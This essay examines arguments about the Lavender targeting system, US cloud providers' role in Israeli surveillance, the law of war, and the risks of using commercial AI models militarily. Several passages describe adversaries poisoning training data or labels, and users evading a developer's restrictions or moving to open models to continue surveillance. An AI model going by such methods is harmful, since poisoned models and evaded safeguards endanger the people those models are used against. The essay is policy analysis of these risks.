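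The officers' account also suggests that accuracy was not the main problem. A limit of 15 civilian deaths per junior militant applies even when the target really is a militant. One officer described a typical house as holding one Hamas operative and ten other people, mostly women and children, so even a perfect classifier would have led to many civilian deaths. Whittaker does mention the families and neighbours, but the comparison with a misplaced ad draws attention to wrongly chosen targets, when much of the killing resulted from how many civilian deaths the army allowed in strikes on real militants.

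### Did Lavender run on American clouds?

Whittaker concluded that Lavender "almost certainly" relied on large US cloud companies for surveillance and data processing, and possibly for building the model. She reasoned that storing and processing this much data "all but requires" their infrastructure. In May 2024 this was an informed guess, as she offered no document or witness to support it.

An Associated Press investigation has since found, according to Fortune's summary, that the Israeli military used Microsoft's Azure cloud platform to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance. The military could then cross-check this material with its own AI targeting systems. In May, Microsoft (2025) responded that it had found "no evidence" that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers,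 or what Israel's defence ministry did in a government cloud supplied by other companies.

In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian, drew on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and leaked company documents. Unit 8200 had previously kept the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers. With Azure, it could store the calls of millions of Palestinians, and sources described its aim as "a million calls an hour". The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July, but did not indicate how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said that the unit had used the stored calls to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza.

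The IDF replied that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data. Microsoft's findings soon made that hard to believe. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled a ministry unit's subscriptions to these services. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* reports that the general manager of Microsoft Israel later left, and that journalism rather than criticism from staff had prompted the company to act.

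Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, left the factual findings unchanged. Microsoft's lawyers had examined only the company's business records. As The Decoder pointed out, nobody on the company's side looked at the military data itself, so the review could not have established whether any of it fed a targeting system. Microsoft still sells other services to the ministry.

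Less is known about Google and Amazon, which share Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. +972 had earlier reported that the army stored some internal data with Amazon. *Israel/OPT* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reported that Unit 8200 planned to move its collection of calls to Amazon's cloud after Microsoft cut the unit off. When EFF asked both companies how they were keeping their human rights promises, neither gave a substantive answer.

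Whittaker was right that Israeli mass surveillance of Palestinians relied heavily on an American cloud company, and there is testimony that the surveillance helped to plan strikes. But this does not show that Lavender ran on Azure or used the recordings stored there, and the August 2025 investigation does not mention Lavender.

The evidence on Lavender itself supports "quite possibly" better than her "almost certainly". The army first used the tool from the 2023 presentation during fighting in May 2021, several months before Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive to arrange the Azure project, so an early version of the tool cannot have depended on that project. One source also said that buying servers would have been much cheaper than moving the data to Microsoft, which suggests that the army may have had a choice. A rating system that works from contacts, phone changes and addresses also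 needs far less storage than millions of hours of audio.

### A ban, and the law as it stands

Whittaker supports a demand by the German Forum of Computer Scientists for Peace and Social Responsibility to ban "practices of targeted killing with supporting systems" as a war crime. She also quotes the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who wants a ban on machines with the power and discretion to take human lives. An army could say that Lavender has no such discretion because an officer approves each strike, so Guterres's ban might not cover it. The German ban would, but it might also cover a strike on a commander whom analysts had identified over several months with the help of a database. Its supporters would need to say how much the software has to contribute before the killing becomes a crime.

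International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, has no special rule for systems like Lavender, but its general rules apply to anyone who uses one. Attackers must distinguish between civilians and military targets. In its statement, the IDF takes the widely held view that members of an organised armed group and people taking a direct part in hostilities are lawful targets. Under that view, merely having phone records similar to a member's does not make a police officer or relative a lawful target. When there is doubt, attackers must presume that a person is a civilian, and Human Rights Watch argues that a suspicion score in effect reverses this presumption. The law sets no percentage for doubt. Still, attackers must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, so an army that expects one name in ten to be wrong has a reason to check each name.

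Even when the target is lawful, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Sarah Harrison, a former US Defense Department lawyer quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, said that 15 civilian deaths might sometimes be proportionate, but that an army cannot fix a tolerable number for a whole category of targets. The IDF says much the same about its own procedures, so the dispute on this point is mostly about whether the officers are telling the truth about the fixed limits. If they are, the army broke a rule it says it follows.

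A war crime is harder to prove because, under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor generally has to show that the attacker meant to hit civilians or knew that the harm to them would be clearly excessive. An officer who bombed the wrong man could say he believed the high score the system had given that man. The crime Whittaker wants could address such cases if it covered the decision to rely on these scores without checking them.

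## Commercial AI models in military use

The Israeli military reportedly built Lavender itself, but Whittaker's third argument is about the foundation models that armies buy from commercial developers. She makes it jointly with Myers West and the safety engineer Khlaaf in *Mind the Gap*.

### From bioweapons to target lists

Khlaaf and colleagues first argue that the 2024 debate over AI and national security had misplaced priorities, because it focused mostly on the risk that a model might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. This concern led to two kinds of proposal. One was to set a computing threshold, as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did by requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The other was to restrict the release of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, since anyone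 who has the weights can run the model.

Neither proposal had much to do with how armies were already using AI, which was for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR). This covers finding, watching and selecting targets. When Whittaker announced the paper, she wrote that "the focus on hypothetical AI bioweapons is warping policy" and drawing attention away from harms that were already happening.

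Khlaaf and colleagues write that companies train commercial models on material they scrape from the web or buy from data brokers, much of it about identifiable people. These personal details can also help intelligence officers. They are hard to remove, because attackers can sometimes recover training data by querying a model, and attempts to make a model "unlearn" a record can expose it. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that commercial models link civilians' data to target lists, and that no method reliably prevents this.

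Using a commercial model could also put the army's own security at risk. Nobody can say exactly where all of the model's training data came from, or who labelled it and rated the model's answers. An adversary could tamper with the data, labels or ratings long before an army buys the model, and could also try to trick the finished model with misleading inputs. Engineers who build weapons or nuclear plants normally insist on traceability, a record of every component and how it was made, but commercial models do not come with such a record.

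The authors ask policymakers to consider five things:

1. Treat personal information in training data as a national security risk, perhaps by building on existing data protection rules.
2. Require traceability for any military AI system.
3. Assess whether armies can develop their own foundation models without building on commercial ones, and whether these would be more accurate and keep intelligence safer.
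4. Limit the flow of citizens' personal data to adversaries, including through models trained on it.
5. Protect human rights, for instance by stopping governments from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain.

Khlaaf and colleagues write that it "may be necessary" to insulate military AI from commercial models. The AI Now Institute's summary of their paper puts this more strongly, as "will be necessary." The researchers also admit that a model built only for the military would still make mistakes and could still leak data.

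### What the argument rests on

*Mind the Gap* is a policy analysis based on published research and press reports, and it includes no experiments or tests of military systems. The research on attacks is fairly strong, since computer scientists had demonstrated many of them on real models. The evidence that armies were using foundation models for ISTAR was much weaker in October 2024 and consisted largely of sales pitches. Microsoft had suggested that images from DALL-E could help Pentagon computers recognise things on the battlefield, and the contractor Primer was advertising software to write targeting reports from public sources.

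Events have since filled this gap. US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" during the strikes on Iran, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*

The deaths that the paper describes, though, came from other systems, mainly Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy?, which Khlaaf and colleagues concede are "not foundation models themselves". Defense One's article about the paper, *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense*, mistakenly called Lavender and Where's Daddy? foundation models. Khlaaf and colleagues treat the three systems as a precedent in which an army relied on error-prone predictions from personal data and many civilians died.

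Lavender is a good warning about how armies behave. Officers who spent 20 seconds on each of its names would probably not spend much longer on a chatbot's. But it is a poor argument for separating military from commercial AI. As far as anyone outside knows, Lavender is a purpose-built military system trained on intelligence the army gathered, so separation would not have protected the people on its list.

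*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025), a follow-up that Whittaker did not co-write, reports that the Israeli military uses foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications. These models are less accurate in Arabic than in English. If the translations feed into systems like Lavender, translation errors add to the systems' own errors. For illustration, if a translation is right 95% of the time, a system's rating is right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, both will be right only 85.5% of the time.

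### Computing thresholds since 2024

Khlaaf and colleagues objected that the reporting rule in Biden's executive order left out nearly all military use of foundation models, because "almost no existing models" passed its threshold of 10^26 operations. They were right at the time. Trump revoked the order in 2025, as the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* notes, not long after their paper appeared. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, identifies xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, as the first model known to have passed the threshold. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending mainly on investment, so the rule would soon cover too many models if it were still in force.

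The paper also objected that computing power is a bad measure of what a model can do. This seems too strong. Epoch AI considers computing power a useful proxy, because models trained with more of it tend to score better on tests. But it is only a proxy, and even analysts who favour military use of commercial AI have doubted that the 10^26 threshold captures the right models.

For surveillance, the case against thresholds is stronger now than it was in 2024. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes state-linked groups in several countries using Claude to monitor people. All of them used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models rather than the more powerful Fable or Mythos class. Biden's order also required developers to report their training runs and how they protected their weights, but not which armies or police forces were using their models. It would therefore have missed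 most ISTAR uses however many models it covered.

### Is biological risk still hypothetical?

The word "hypothetical" was defensible in 2024. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Washington defence think tank CSIS, cited exercises on biological weapons in which teams with a language model did about as well as teams without one.

Anthropic reports that its tests clearly showed its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, to be well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It can no longer say this of its current models, so it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that block a wide range of biology questions, including many from people with peaceful aims. Anthropic also described five cases in which scientists evaded its regional restrictions and used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. It does not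 allege that any of them meant harm.

None of this proves that AI has helped anyone make a weapon, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in portraying its models as powerful. But it also loses business when it turns away legitimate researchers, which suggests that its concern is sincere. People who put CBRN risk first can also argue that an engineered pandemic could kill far more people than any targeting system, so even a small probability of one justifies a lot of attention.

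The two concerns also compete less than Whittaker's phrase about warped policy implies. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*, which includes tests of whether a model can work out where someone is from fragments of information. On some military and intelligence tasks, the models could do what previously only a few highly trained experts could. Khlaaf and colleagues accused policymakers of neglecting these uses, and Anthropic, at least, now measures them alongside biological risk.

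### Tasks outside the training data

Khlaaf and colleagues also claim that the neural networks behind foundation models "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution and training data sets". Khlaaf and West repeated this claim in 2025 and added that this limitation raises serious doubts about using the models in the fog of war.

Read literally, the claim is false. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. The conjecture concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems, and it had been open until then, so the model had no earlier proof to copy. According to Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. One could defend the claim by saying that all of mathematics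 lies within the "distribution" because the models have read so many proofs, but then an army could no longer use the claim to predict which tasks a model will fail at.

A weaker version of the worry is still reasonable. A model working on a formal proof can make a hundred bad attempts and discard them, because software can check each line. Nobody can check a target list that way before a strike, and the enemy is trying to mislead whoever compiles it. The mathematical results show that these models can solve new problems, but they don't measure how often the models go wrong when nothing catches their mistakes.

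The war with Iran has not settled whether AI systems are too unreliable for military use. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's successor to the software that Google's staff protested against. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that AI systems had largely done what their programmers intended. That is some evidence that the systems are reliable enough to use, but it doesn't show how many of the targets were correct. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, thought that leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory.

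### Whose data the operators used

The paper's main prediction, that adversaries would use commercial models for surveillance and targeting, has come true. According to Anthropic, an Iranian unit had Claude analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts and picked 39 opposition accounts to monitor. A group aligned with the Chinese government used it to profile Uyghurs in Syria from messages in more than 100 WhatsApp groups. Another China-based user built software to rank air defence targets and switched its default scenario to Taiwan partway through. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports that an Iran-linked group also used Claude to try to target American naval forces.

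In the surveillance cases, however, the operators mostly supplied the personal data themselves. They used Claude to read, sort and translate it, or to write the software that collected it. There is little sign that they needed anything the model had learned in training about particular people. Removing personal data from training sets, the first of the paper's five considerations, would barely have slowed them.

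Whittaker came close to this point when she told Defense One that Ukraine could not build anything like Lavender because it lacks detailed surveillance data on Russia's population. If so, an army chiefly needs data on the people it wants to target, and a commercial model cannot replace that data. This makes the fourth consideration, on the flow of personal data, the most valuable of the five. Whittaker argued in the same interview that broader American privacy law would reduce adversaries' access to such data. That seems right, though it would not stop a government from tapping its own phone networks.

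Khlaaf and colleagues thought controls on model weights were futile because attackers can extract so much from a closed model by querying it. What the operators did next also undermines this argument. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic has seen banned users switch to open models, and that Mali's government ended up running its surveillance platform locally on other models. A company can't withdraw a model once users have downloaded it, so restrictions may come too late for those already in circulation. But the release of weights clearly matters for surveillance as well as for bioweapons.

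### Should armies build their own?

Some people inside the military also distrust commercial models. Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, said commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using them in operations. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), a review of the field, cites the view that armies must develop their own models to embrace the technology fully.

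The biggest objection to building national models is cost. The Belfer Center study group points out that few smaller states can afford the staff, computers and data to build one, whereas they can license a commercial model. A rich country could pay, but it would have to keep up with companies that spend tens of billions of dollars, and a worse model might misidentify more people. The study group thinks it plausible that better AI will reduce such errors, and mentions warning systems that can pause an attack when they detect civilians, but it gives no figures on lives saved.

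CSIS suggests adapting open models as a middle course. The Pentagon could run them on its own computers without having to vet an outside developer, and different contractors could compete to maintain them. CSIS compares this to a helicopter purchase in which the US Army turned down a bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper because it fell short of the Army's requirements for open design. Running a model locally would keep the military's questions secret, but it would not provide traceability, since anything an adversary had planted in the training data would still be in the downloaded model.

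The position in *Mind the Gap* also has supporters with quite different motives. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) warns that a supplier could limit a military's choices by changing its policies or withdrawing its service. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes that concern easy to understand. Separation would solve that problem too, but an army that owns its model has no supplier whose staff might object to how it is used, as Google's staff did in 2018.

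### How safe is safe enough?

In their follow-up, Khlaaf and West focus less on where a model comes from than on whether anyone has shown that it is safe enough for a particular job. This seems to be the better question because it applies equally to ChatGPT and Lavender and doesn't depend on any assumption about what neural networks can never do.

Khlaaf and West take their standard from nuclear engineering. Chauncey Starr, who pioneered the field's risk analysis, proposed that nuclear power should pose no more danger than the ordinary risks of life, which he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that experts should measure such risks and that democratic institutions should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies now do both. They accuse the companies of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the terms of safety engineering but changing their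 definitions. A traditional safety case, for example, is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting. AI companies apply the term to much vaguer claims, such as that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe.

Khlaaf and West reproduce a reliability scale that starts at 90% for its lowest level and rises to more than 99.99% for its highest. Lavender's reported 90% accuracy would only just reach the lowest level, although engineers devised the scale for safety equipment rather than lists of people.

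The paper is least convincing where Khlaaf and West refuse to use human performance as a benchmark. They reason that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. That is a good reason to test for those failures separately, but a commander deciding whether to replace a tired analyst with a model still needs to know which makes more mistakes.

Either comparison requires someone to do the testing. In 2025, after the Pentagon awarded contracts to four developers of commercial models, Khlaaf said the department had recently halved its operational testing office. She told DefenseScoop, in remarks republished by the AI Now Institute, that proper assessments usually take much longer than these awards had allowed.
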